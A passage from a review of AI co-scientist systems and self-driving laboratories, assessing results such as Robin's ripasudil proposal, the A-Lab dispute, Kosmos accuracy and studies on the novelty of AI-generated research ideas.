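Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to others. Robin also analyzes the results and uses them to propose the next round of experiments. It has two agents for searching the literature, Crow and Falcon, and one for analyzing data, Finch. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness.

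Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, and suggested a cell experiment for each. Its top choice was to boost phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might help the cells do this.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as the judge, ranking the drugs by comparing pairs in a tournament much like Co-Scientist's. Ghareeb and colleagues wrote the judge's prompt using experts' comparisons. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. The judge therefore reproduces the experts' preferences fairly well and is more consistent than they are, but these figures don't measure whether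 the preferred drugs work.

The researchers tested the top five. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of photoreceptors, which these cells clear away in the eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. One, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase (ROCK), increased uptake of the beads. Robin then recommended measuring gene activity in the treated cells. Finch found that *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats, had become three times as active, and the researchers suggest it as a possible drug target.

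Robin produced a second list of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which is approved in Japan for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the control, but a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase.

The gap between a 650% rise and a 75% rise is large. Ghareeb and colleagues report both figures, but they put Finch's in the main text and the human one in a parenthesis that points to the supplement. They describe the two methods as similar, except that the person also subtracted background signal, which was minimal, so most of the gap remains unexplained. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions, but for ripasudil in the preprint, they confirmed only the direction of the effect, not its size.

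The claim that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 is also uncertain, because the researchers used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar, and the dose could explain the difference. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need several doses and longer exposure. Like the AML experiment, the test did not include drugs that experts had picked without the system for comparison.

All of these experiments used a standard laboratory cell line. In an updated announcement, FutureHouse (2025) says the *Nature* version adds tests in primary human retinal cells, which are closer to the cells in a patient's eye. None of these results shows that ripasudil would preserve anyone's sight, and Nature Asia notes that the candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

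Robin was less autonomous than a summary of the loop suggests. People chose the disease, decided how many drugs to test, ran every experiment, and told Finch what kind of analysis to do. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Finch relies heavily on prompts from domain experts, and that the cycle continues until a person is satisfied with a candidate. They first built Robin as an agent that chose which tool to use next, but it nearly always used the tools in the same order, so they replaced it with a fixed program.

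Robin still went from hypothesis to result to a better hypothesis, which few systems had done. Completing that loop once shows that the process can work, but it is little evidence of reliability. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI scientists, but they call the full loop "still often anecdotal".

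### Were these findings already in print?

Critics of the bacterial result point to a 2023 paper in which Penadés's team reported that these genetic elements take phage tails to spread. Co-Scientist had this paper as input. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a blog post that repeats other writers' criticism, criticizes the BBC for leaving this out of its coverage of the discovery.

The 2023 paper didn't contain the whole answer. The team then thought that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It later found that the particles can also pick up free tails outside the cell, which is how they reach other species. Co-Scientist therefore had to take one more step. It may have considered the team's assumption and rejected it, or it may never have picked up the assumption at all. Running the system on the same question with and without the 2023 paper would help show how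 much of the answer the paper supplied.

Penadés does not really dispute the critics' facts. He has said that everything was already published "but in different bits", and that the system put the pieces together. In remarks quoted in a forum thread titled *sparks of original thought*, he adds that the other four hypotheses also made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. That hypothesis would be a better test of originality than the famous one, if experiments support it.

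ArnoldIT also relays the objection that researchers had already studied the liver drugs as treatments for fibrosis. The post gives no details, so it is weak evidence by itself. If the objection is right, the organoid results would still show that Co-Scientist can pick out drugs that work, but they would be much weaker evidence that it can find new ones.

Robin's suggestion also had precedents. Ghareeb and colleagues cite earlier work in which Y-27632 restored phagocytosis in retinal cells, and they traced the suggestion to one paper in Robin's literature search that reported such an effect in cells from human donors. Other researchers had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. The team claims as new only the proposal to treat the dry form with these drugs because of their effect on phagocytosis.

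Some people online called the ripasudil proposal obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse replied in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed the treatment before, and that people would have found it very difficult to reach the idea without the agents. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, said he welcomed the criticism because it meant people found the idea believable. The team also conceded that ripasudil was not a "move 37" moment, a reference to a famously surprising move by AlphaGo.

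The claim that nobody had proposed the treatment is easier to check than the claim about difficulty. One earlier proposal in the literature would refute it, and neither The Scientist nor the preprint mentions one. Checking the claim about difficulty would require comparing Robin with specialists given the same papers and a similar amount of time. FutureHouse makes a stronger claim to novelty for another of Robin's suggestions, KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. It says nobody had used KL001 in humans or proposed it for macular degeneration, and that to its knowledge the mechanism is also new.

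In both disputes, the two sides mostly agree that the system combined published findings into a proposal that, as far as anyone has shown, had not itself been published. They disagree about how much credit that deserves. The distinction may not matter much to a drug developer, because an overlooked combination can help patients as much as an original idea. It matters more for judging how far such a system can go beyond what people have already written. Judging that requires systematic studies of novelty rather than a few showcase findings.

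### Kosmos and OpenScientist

Most of what a co-scientist writes never reaches a laboratory. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured how often such statements are right. The Kosmos system comes from Edison Scientific, which shares leaders with FutureHouse. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, its agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. They share their findings through a "world model", a structured record that the system updates after each cycle and uses to choose the next tasks.

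The team asked expert scientists to grade 102 statements from three Kosmos reports as supported or refuted. The graders did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and had to do their own analysis or literature search. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the rate varied by statement type. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Share judged accurate | Implied count |
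|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Kosmos did worst on synthesis statements, which interpret the data and the literature together to produce a hypothesis. About three in five were correct, but with only 19 statements, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The team also chose the three reports itself and described them as representative.

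In one example from the same paper, Kosmos drew an overconfident conclusion from a sound analysis. It received unpublished measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, and correctly found that the cooling mainly affected the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its estimates for the 15 leading chemicals matched the human team's almost exactly. This is a good check on its calculations but does not replicate the experiment, because both analyses used the same data. Kosmos then concluded that the cells were recycling old nucleotides and not making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the measurements covered how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were producing it.

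Collaborating scientists estimated that the findings from one 20-cycle run would have taken them about six months to produce. The team calculated about four months, assuming 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. Neither estimate accounts for the time needed to find the wrong statements, which read much like the correct ones.

OpenScientist is an open-source system for biomedical data whose developers published a list of its mistakes. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one study, it analyzed blood tests and brain scans from 325 people and found that %pTau217 was the best single blood marker of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. A separate human analysis found the same. The system needed ten runs to get a clean result. In earlier runs, it read empty spreadsheet cells as zeros, so it counted people with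 no brain scan as free of amyloid. It also treated duplicate records as separate people and used a cutoff from the literature instead of the study's own.

The researchers fixed these errors by cleaning the data and making the instructions more explicit. They recognized the errors because they knew the dataset and had an independent analysis to compare with. Someone using the system on a new question would have no such analysis and might not know the dataset either.

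Roberts and colleagues also gave the system a negative control, which few such evaluations do. OpenScientist generated hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, progresses, then tested them on data from other patients and on a scrambled dataset that should have contained no real patterns. According to the March 2026 preprint, it appropriately rejected the hypotheses in the scrambled data. *Nature Medicine* published the study in November, but the summary in Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026) describes a weaker signal in the randomized controls rather than none. The published version adds a blinded comparison in which the system agreed with an independent human analysis. Frontier notes that none of the five case studies compares what researchers find with and without the system, and that experiments have yet to confirm hypotheses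 such as its proposed link between tau, another protein involved in Alzheimer's, and the acidity of the compartments where cells break down waste.

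## What have self-driving laboratories found, and how much did they decide themselves?

Co-Scientist and Robin left the experiments to people. In a self-driving laboratory, robots make and measure each sample, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. People still decide a lot, because they set the goal before this loop starts and step in to repair it.

### How the loop chooses its next experiment

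Most self-driving laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings in few tests. A *surrogate model*, which is a statistical model fitted to the results so far, gives a predicted result $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for any untested candidate $x$. The standard deviation is large where the laboratory has tested nothing similar. An *acquisition function* combines the two values into a score for how worthwhile testing $x$ would be, and the laboratory tests the candidate with the highest score.

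A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a test would beat the best result so far, $f^*$, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If the surrogate's predictions follow a bell curve, this is

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu(x)-f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-f^*}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under it to the left of $z$.

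Suppose the best yield so far is 68%, and the laboratory has two candidate recipes. Recipe A resembles recipes it has already run, so the surrogate predicts a yield of 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Recipe B uses an ingredient the laboratory has rarely tried, and the surrogate predicts 64% with a standard deviation of 12 points. A has an 84% chance of beating the record and B only 37%, but A is unlikely to beat it by much, whereas B could. The expected improvement is 2.2 points for A and 3.1 for B, so the laboratory tries B first, even though B will probably do worse. If B then yields 58%, the surrogate lowers its predictions for similar recipes and their standard deviations shrink, so the laboratory tries A next.

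Before the experiments begin, people decide which ingredients and temperatures count as candidates, what the instrument measures, and when to stop. A laboratory that runs this way is a narrow tool, even if it needs little or no human help while running. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier examples that optimized the yield of carbon nanotubes and the performance of solar cells.

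The method also depends on the quality of the measurements. A surrogate model can account for random noise, but if the instrument's software consistently misidentifies a substance, the model will learn that error.

### The A-Lab

The best-known dispute about a self-driving laboratory was over this kind of problem. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating solid ingredients. In 2023 its builders announced that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted (71%) in 17 days, as Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* reported. Their paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

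The A-Lab's builders chose what it would try to make. They took the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials, and cross-checked them against the predictions of GNoME, a Google DeepMind model. They kept only compounds that should be stable or nearly stable and should not react with air. The laboratory then had to find a recipe for each.

A machine-learning model trained on published syntheses first proposed up to five recipes by analogy with similar compounds, and a second model suggested a heating temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target compound made up half or less of the product, an algorithm called ARROWS3 designed further recipes.

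ARROWS3 relies on chemistry rather than a general-purpose surrogate model. It is based on the assumption that solids mostly react two at a time, and it avoids intermediate compounds that leave little energy to drive the last step. The first recipes for one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, stalled at two intermediates with only 8 millielectronvolts per atom left to release. ARROWS3 found a route through a different intermediate with 77 millielectronvolts per atom left, and the yield rose by about 70%. The laboratory also recorded which pairs had reacted so it could skip recipes that would lead to intermediates it had already seen, which cut the number of recipes to search by as much as 80%.

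Most of the successes did not need this step. By the corrected count, the A-Lab made 36 compounds, 30 of them from recipes based on the literature. ARROWS3, the part of the loop that learns from its own experiments, improved the yield of nine targets. The first recipes had failed to produce six of these at all, so ARROWS3 accounts for about one success in six. The other 30 successes are evidence that published recipes carry over well to similar compounds, and that a robot can try many of them. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, and about 30% worked.

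People disputed the next step, how the A-Lab read the X-ray patterns. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Chemists normally compare a new sample's pattern with measured patterns of known compounds. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so its software simulated them from the computed structures. Machine-learning models then estimated which compounds were in the powder, and automated Rietveld refinement confirmed the estimate. Rietveld refinement adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.

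In 2024 Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues published a reanalysis of the A-Lab's claimed products in *PRX Energy* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automated refinement was unreliable, so some of the powders probably did not contain the compound that the software reported. They also argued that many of the supposedly new ordered compounds were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The database lists each compound with every element in its own fixed positions, but in a real crystal two similar metals often share the same positions at random.

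In their *Author Correction* (2026), the A-Lab's builders, Szymanski and colleagues, narrowed their claim of novelty but stood by most of their identifications. They say that readers had misinterpreted the claim, and that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "novel materials" in the original title, which the correction removes. They also removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. They then reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 and judging the other four inconclusive because the target's pattern was too close to those of other known compounds. Reviewers checked the new analysis for *Nature*.

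The corrected success rate is 63%, not far below the original 71%, but it rests on a looser criterion. Szymanski and colleagues now count a synthesis as a success if it forms the target in either its ordered or its partly disordered version, and many of the successful samples contain prominent by-products. The 36 successes are therefore compounds that the laboratory made without having seen a recipe for them. This result is useful for automating synthesis, but it isn't a count of discoveries.

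The weak point was the software that identified what the robots had made. The robots themselves worked throughout, and nobody in the dispute claimed that they had mixed the wrong powders. Errors in identification affect the search as well as the final count, because the A-Lab stops working on a target once the software identifies it as most of the sample. A false positive would therefore end the search before the lab had succeeded.

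People also had to help with some of the failures. Of the 17 targets the A-Lab did not make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Chemists usually regrind the product and heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the algorithm could not choose to do this. When the researchers did this by hand, they made two more of the targets.

### Two laboratories with a fixed goal

The 2023 system used specialized models. In several of the 2026 projects, a general language model designs the experiments, although people may have just as much control over the goal.

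OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks asked GPT-5 to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. Cell-free protein synthesis combines DNA with machinery extracted from cells, energy sources, salts and many other ingredients. There are so many possible mixtures that *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* calls the process a suitable and challenging test. Companies already use it, including to make luveltamab tazevibulin, an antibody joined to a drug.

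GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small reactions. A program rejected any design that the equipment could not carry out, Ginkgo's robots ran the others, and the data went back to GPT-5 for the next round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that after six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of producing the protein was 40% below the best earlier result for plates of this kind. Reagent costs fell by 57%.

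It isn't clear how much of this gain came from GPT-5's own experiments and how much came from reading. GPT-5 set the record only after the team gave it a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, and OpenAI says many of its mixtures beat the earlier best immediately after that. A run with the papers but without experimental feedback would help separate the two effects, and a classical optimizer given the same number of reactions would show whether the language model was needed.

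The result is easier to trust than the A-Lab's. The protein, sfGFP, glows, so the instruments could estimate each mixture's yield by measuring the light. GPT-5 could not change that reading, and nobody had to identify an unknown substance. But OpenAI tested only one protein in one cell-free system, and warns that yields depend on oxygen and vessel shape. People also had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents.

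AutoDNA, a laboratory for work with DNA and RNA, lets non-experts make requests in ordinary language. In its most complex demonstration, it worked from one prompt to store data as DNA and read it back, using more than 20 instruments and over 9,300 hardware steps in about 200 hours. The user set the goal, and the software adjusted the procedure during the run based on the state of the instruments. The result is easy to check by comparing the data that comes out with the data that went in.

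AutoDNA's task did not require a discovery. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* grades laboratories partly by who plans the experiments and who debugs them. On that scale, AutoDNA would be near Level 3, where people make the plans and give them to an agent in ordinary language. Its run is good evidence that software can complete a very long procedure, which any more ambitious laboratory will need, but it provides little evidence about whether software can choose an experiment worth doing.

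### Laboratories that choose a question

Ross King's latest system studies yeast, as did Adam, his robot scientist of the 2000s. King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built the new system by adding language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot the group had designed for drug discovery. The researchers gave it earlier studies and information about the yeast's genome and metabolism. According to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the system could then identify promising questions, recommend experiments, evaluate the results and refine its understanding.

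People chose the organism and supplied the background knowledge, and King says humans remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results. The system confirmed its hypotheses through laboratory experiments. But the university's announcement doesn't name any of the discoveries or say who dealt with failed experiments, so it is weak evidence of how much the system achieved alone.

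Two projects by Molecule.one, a company in Warsaw and San Francisco, provide much more detail. Its system Maria combines AI models for chemistry with a robotic laboratory that runs reactions in volumes of a few millionths of a liter. In both projects, the company connected Maria to a general language model and let the combined system look for a research topic.

The first, with GPT-5.4, improved Chan-Lam coupling, a copper-based reaction that chemists use to attach aromatic rings to drug-like molecules. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* quotes Piotr Byrski, who runs Molecule.one, on who did what. Scientists wrote the prompts. GPT-5.4 proposed the reaction and the hypothesis that a mild oxidant such as TEMPO would improve it. People approved the experiments and made minor corrections to the procedures. Maria planned and ran them, GPT-5.4 reanalyzed the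 data and proposed a second round, and people did the final validation and wrote the paper. The project took three months, according to Jastrzębski in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*.

Maria ran 10,080 reactions. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) calls the additive surprising. Chemists then repeated 14 representative reactions by hand at a larger scale. The additive raised the yield in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight. This is better confirmation than most systems in this field get, because the chemists used different equipment and did not depend on Maria's analysis.

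Byrski describes the use of TEMPO in this reaction as "underexplored" and says the project was the first to test it broadly. Molecule.one searched the chemical literature with a standard tool, and four outside chemists agreed the result was new enough to publish. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have picked out a neglected idea that was worth testing at scale. That is a contribution, though a smaller one than finding a reaction nobody had thought of.

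### Gemini, Maria and 384 experiments

The second project, with Google DeepMind, began on October 2, 2026, and used the language model Gemini 4 Argon. The team asked the system for ideas much as a professor might ask a graduate student, suggesting that it consider promising new reagents and requiring a "one-pot" method, in which every step happens in the same container. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the system had an idea and a detailed plan within three days.

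The idea was to join two common kinds of building block, amines and aldehydes, by a bond between carbon atoms. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* outlines the method. A well-known reaction links the two through a nitrogen atom, then a second reaction removes the nitrogen and joins the carbon atoms on either side of it. Chemists call such a precise change to a molecule's framework skeletal editing. Many drugs contain the resulting structure, so the idea had commercial value.

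Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, each with a different combination of starting materials. Chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots ran it two days later. The experiments produced some promising intermediates, but almost none lost the nitrogen as planned.

Chemists then ran their own tests on the products and traced the problem to two incompatible ingredients that were present in nearly all of the experiments. UA.News notes that neither the people nor the AI had spotted this beforehand. The chemists had also reviewed the plan, so it would be unfair to count the mistake only against the AI.

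The failure shows a limit of testing on this scale. The 384 experiments varied the starting materials, but nearly all had the same flaw, so they revealed little more about whether the method worked at all than a single experiment would have. A pilot run of a few reactions might have exposed the problem much more cheaply. One of the AI's designs left out the ingredient that caused the problem, and that design worked.

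The recovery was a joint effort. According to Internetua's Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report (2026), the chemists ran several experiments themselves, then told Gemini and Maria to replace the ingredient and vary the other conditions. Of the next 96 automated experiments, 37 succeeded. In one of the last runs, the laboratory tried the full one-pot method seven times and succeeded six times. By November 1, the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

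The project ended with 52 compounds, and the reagent costs less than a tenth as much as a specialized alternative, according to Inc. Russia. Thirty-nine of the compounds have no exact match in two large commercial catalogs, which *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* identifies as Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. This suggests that the method reaches molecules that suppliers do not already offer, but it doesn't prove that they are new to science, because a compound can appear in the literature without being for sale. The A-Lab's builders ran into trouble over a similar distinction between materials that were new to their platform and materials that were new to science.

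This laboratory made the broadest decisions for itself of any discussed here. It chose the reaction, which neither the A-Lab nor GPT-5 at Ginkgo could do, and designed the experiments to test it. People set some limits on the topic. The measurements showed within days that the reaction had failed, but not why. People found the reason, which was needed for the next round.

We don't know whether Gemini and Maria would have found the cause without help, because the chemists stepped in after the first failure. The team thinks more computing power would fix some of the system's weaknesses, but that the agents also need further work. It reports that the AI misinterpreted some of the papers it cited. Molecule.one's founders hope eventually to run thousands of such projects in parallel. If each one still needed chemists to work out what had gone wrong, the chemists' time would soon limit how many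 could run.

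## Are their ideas new?

Calling an idea new can mean that nobody has published it or that it is a real advance. The second is a higher bar, because many ideas are unpublished for good reason. When people ask whether a system explores, they usually mean its output as a whole. A thousand unpublished ideas could all be small changes to the same experiment.

Experts' searches for copied work and tests of the filters inside AI scientist systems provide evidence on whether an idea has appeared before. Finding out whether ideas are advances requires carrying them out, and a group at Stanford paid 43 researchers to do that. Measurements of more than 200,000 ideas and a late 2026 experiment with 936 agents provide evidence on how varied a large set of ideas is. Disputes over single findings, like the one over ripasudil, help less because each concerns one idea that somebody chose to publicize.

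### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

In the first large comparison of human and AI research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and perhaps slightly less feasible. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each contributed one idea about new ways of prompting language models. For each human idea, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The agent retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A language model then rewrote all the human and AI ideas in one style, after which experts in a small test did no better than chance at telling them apart. The ratings came from 298 blind reviews by 79 researchers.

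Si and colleagues doubted that even experts could judge novelty reliably from a proposal, so they ran a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the agent 24. The researchers could change details such as the datasets but not the core method. Each spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether the ideas came from humans or the agent. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas.

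| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. But with only 43 projects, none of the differences after execution is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

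The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to understand, since reviewers could now see whether the method worked. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the method had not changed. Human ideas also went to different reviewers as full papers, and their scores barely fell, so some of the AI ideas had probably looked more novel as proposals than they were. Proposal scores were also a poor guide to scores after execution. The AI ideas that reviewers had found more exciting as proposals tended to excite later reviewers less.

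Researchers working on AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 hours for those working on human ideas. The shorter time could have hurt the AI ideas' results, though reviewers rated the code equally good and the projects equally faithful to the original ideas. The human ideas may have been at a disadvantage too, because a researcher with ten days and a $300 fee may not have submitted their best idea. The agent ran on a model from June 2024, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. But anyone who reports that reviewers found a newer model's proposals novel still has to show that the ideas hold up when researchers carry them out.

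### Looking for the original

Neither experiment asked reviewers to search for copying. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 documents written by language models and told them to presume that each was plagiarized and look for its source. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents as new proposals, using the Stanford group's code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 14 were showcase examples: four from the Stanford group and ten papers by the first version of The AI Scientist.

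The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method was an uncredited mix of two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the supposed sources' authors to check. Those authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%), including seven direct copies. Including the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source's authors raises the share to 36%. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

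The showcase examples did no better than the fresh proposals: five of the 14 showcase examples were confirmed cases of copying, compared with seven of the 36 fresh proposals. Every document with a confirmed score of 5 had passed its own system's filter for copies. The Stanford agent's filter removed only about 1% of proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is higher, because their experts had limited time to search. But they have no human-written proposals for comparison, and experts who presume plagiarism will find more of it in anyone's work. Researchers may also be quick to see their own earlier work in someone else's proposal. People routinely combine two or three earlier methods, though they are supposed to cite them. The seven direct copies are the most worrying finding, since a step-by-step match with no citation would be a serious problem in a human proposal too.

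### Why novelty filters disagree

Filtering out old ideas automatically is hard because a search can show that an idea is old by finding one earlier paper, but it can't prove that no such paper exists. The earlier paper may use different words or contain only part of the idea, and somebody has to decide how much overlap is too much.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited seven novelty filters, most of them from AI scientist systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguised 95 recent papers as new proposals, four times each. The mildest disguise changed only the voice, and the strongest rebuilt the argument from a different theoretical starting point. Each filter compared the proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers. It should reject the proposal if the original paper is in the pool and pass it if the original is missing.

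They also wanted ideas that were really new. They had Sonnet 4.6 generate 100 follow-up ideas for each of 30 NeurIPS 2025 papers. They then picked 400 ideas for which none of the contributions appeared in the earlier literature and researchers published at least one after March 2026. A filter that rejects these ideas would have stopped a system from pursuing work that people later thought worth doing.

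| Filter | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Rejected with the original missing | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' agent | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| The AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The other two filters passed every idea that was later published, but one caught only 85 of the disguised papers and the other caught none. The second version of The AI Scientist doesn't give a final verdict on novelty, so Liu and colleagues changed its prompt to require one.

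The top row is hard to reconcile with the plagiarism study. The Stanford filter removed 96% of later-published ideas in the top row, but only about 1% of proposals in the plagiarism study. The procedure was largely the same, but the plagiarism study used an open literature search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, while the top row used a fixed pool of closely related papers with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. So "passed a novelty check" means little unless readers also know which papers the filter searched and which model was the judge.

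Liu and colleagues built their own filter, ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into one to four claims, finds the earlier claims closest to each, and rates how fully they cover it. A stronger model then gives a verdict based on the whole profile. The filter can therefore flag one part of a proposal as old without rejecting the rest. When Liu and colleagues inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov passed 91, CoI-Agent 76, and the first AI Scientist's filter 18.

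The audit is limited because it covers only AI research, hardly tests the literature search, and uses the same model to write and judge the proposals. A language model also decided which ideas people had later published. Still, 407 (14%) of the 3,000 ideas that Sonnet 4.6 generated counted as later published. Its training data ended in January 2026, so it could not have read the papers that appeared after March. Models can evidently anticipate some of what researchers will do next, which is a modest but useful kind of novelty.

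### Language models as judges

Many idea generators choose among their ideas by having a language model rate each one's novelty. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested what happens when a system optimizes for that rating. It used two machine-learning benchmarks that already have complete tables of results. The hypotheses took forms such as "this change helps more when that setting is high", so a computer could check each one exactly.

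They also needed a measure of surprise that did not depend on a judge's taste. A panel of language models estimated in advance how likely each possible claim was, and Yang and Shi calibrated these estimates against the tables. A set of claims then scores

$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h),$$

where $T_h$ is 1 if claim $h$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $\pi_h$ is the panel's calibrated probability. A true claim that the panel gave a 30% chance adds 0.7, and a false one subtracts 0.3. A positive total means that the claims held more often than the panel expected.

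An optimizer then adjusted the generator's procedure to raise the novelty and quality ratings from a Claude Opus judge. The ratings rose for all three generators on both benchmarks, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46% to 68%. This was one optimized procedure from one run, though the fall was large in every test. In a different procedure, the model drafted 30 claims and kept ten, with instructions to pick claims that it believed but expected other models to doubt. This raised $R$ by 1.77 per run for Claude Sonnet on one benchmark without making the claims less accurate. It is unclear why this worked, because Sonnet's choices did not follow the instructions. When asked separately, Sonnet gave at least a 55% chance of being true to only 27% of the claims it kept, compared with 45% of those it rejected. Surprise here is measured against other language models, so experts might have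 found the same claims obvious.

Other studies also suggest that novelty scores from language models are weak evidence, whether they favor the machines or the humans. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Bo Jiang in which ideas that language models rated as more novel did worse in hindsight. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Sinhahajari and colleagues in which model judges preferred machine-written research questions that experts rated lower. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that language models reviewing papers concentrate on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviewers do.

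### How much ground do many ideas cover?

The breadth of a collection of ideas can be measured without judging whether the ideas are good. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They paired five language models with five methods of generating ideas, including versions of The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist. Each run started with five related papers and an instruction to propose something novel. Every method except the simplest could also search for more papers.

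A text-embedding model turned every idea into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For $n$ ideas with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$, breadth is the average distance between pairs:

$$B = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr).$$

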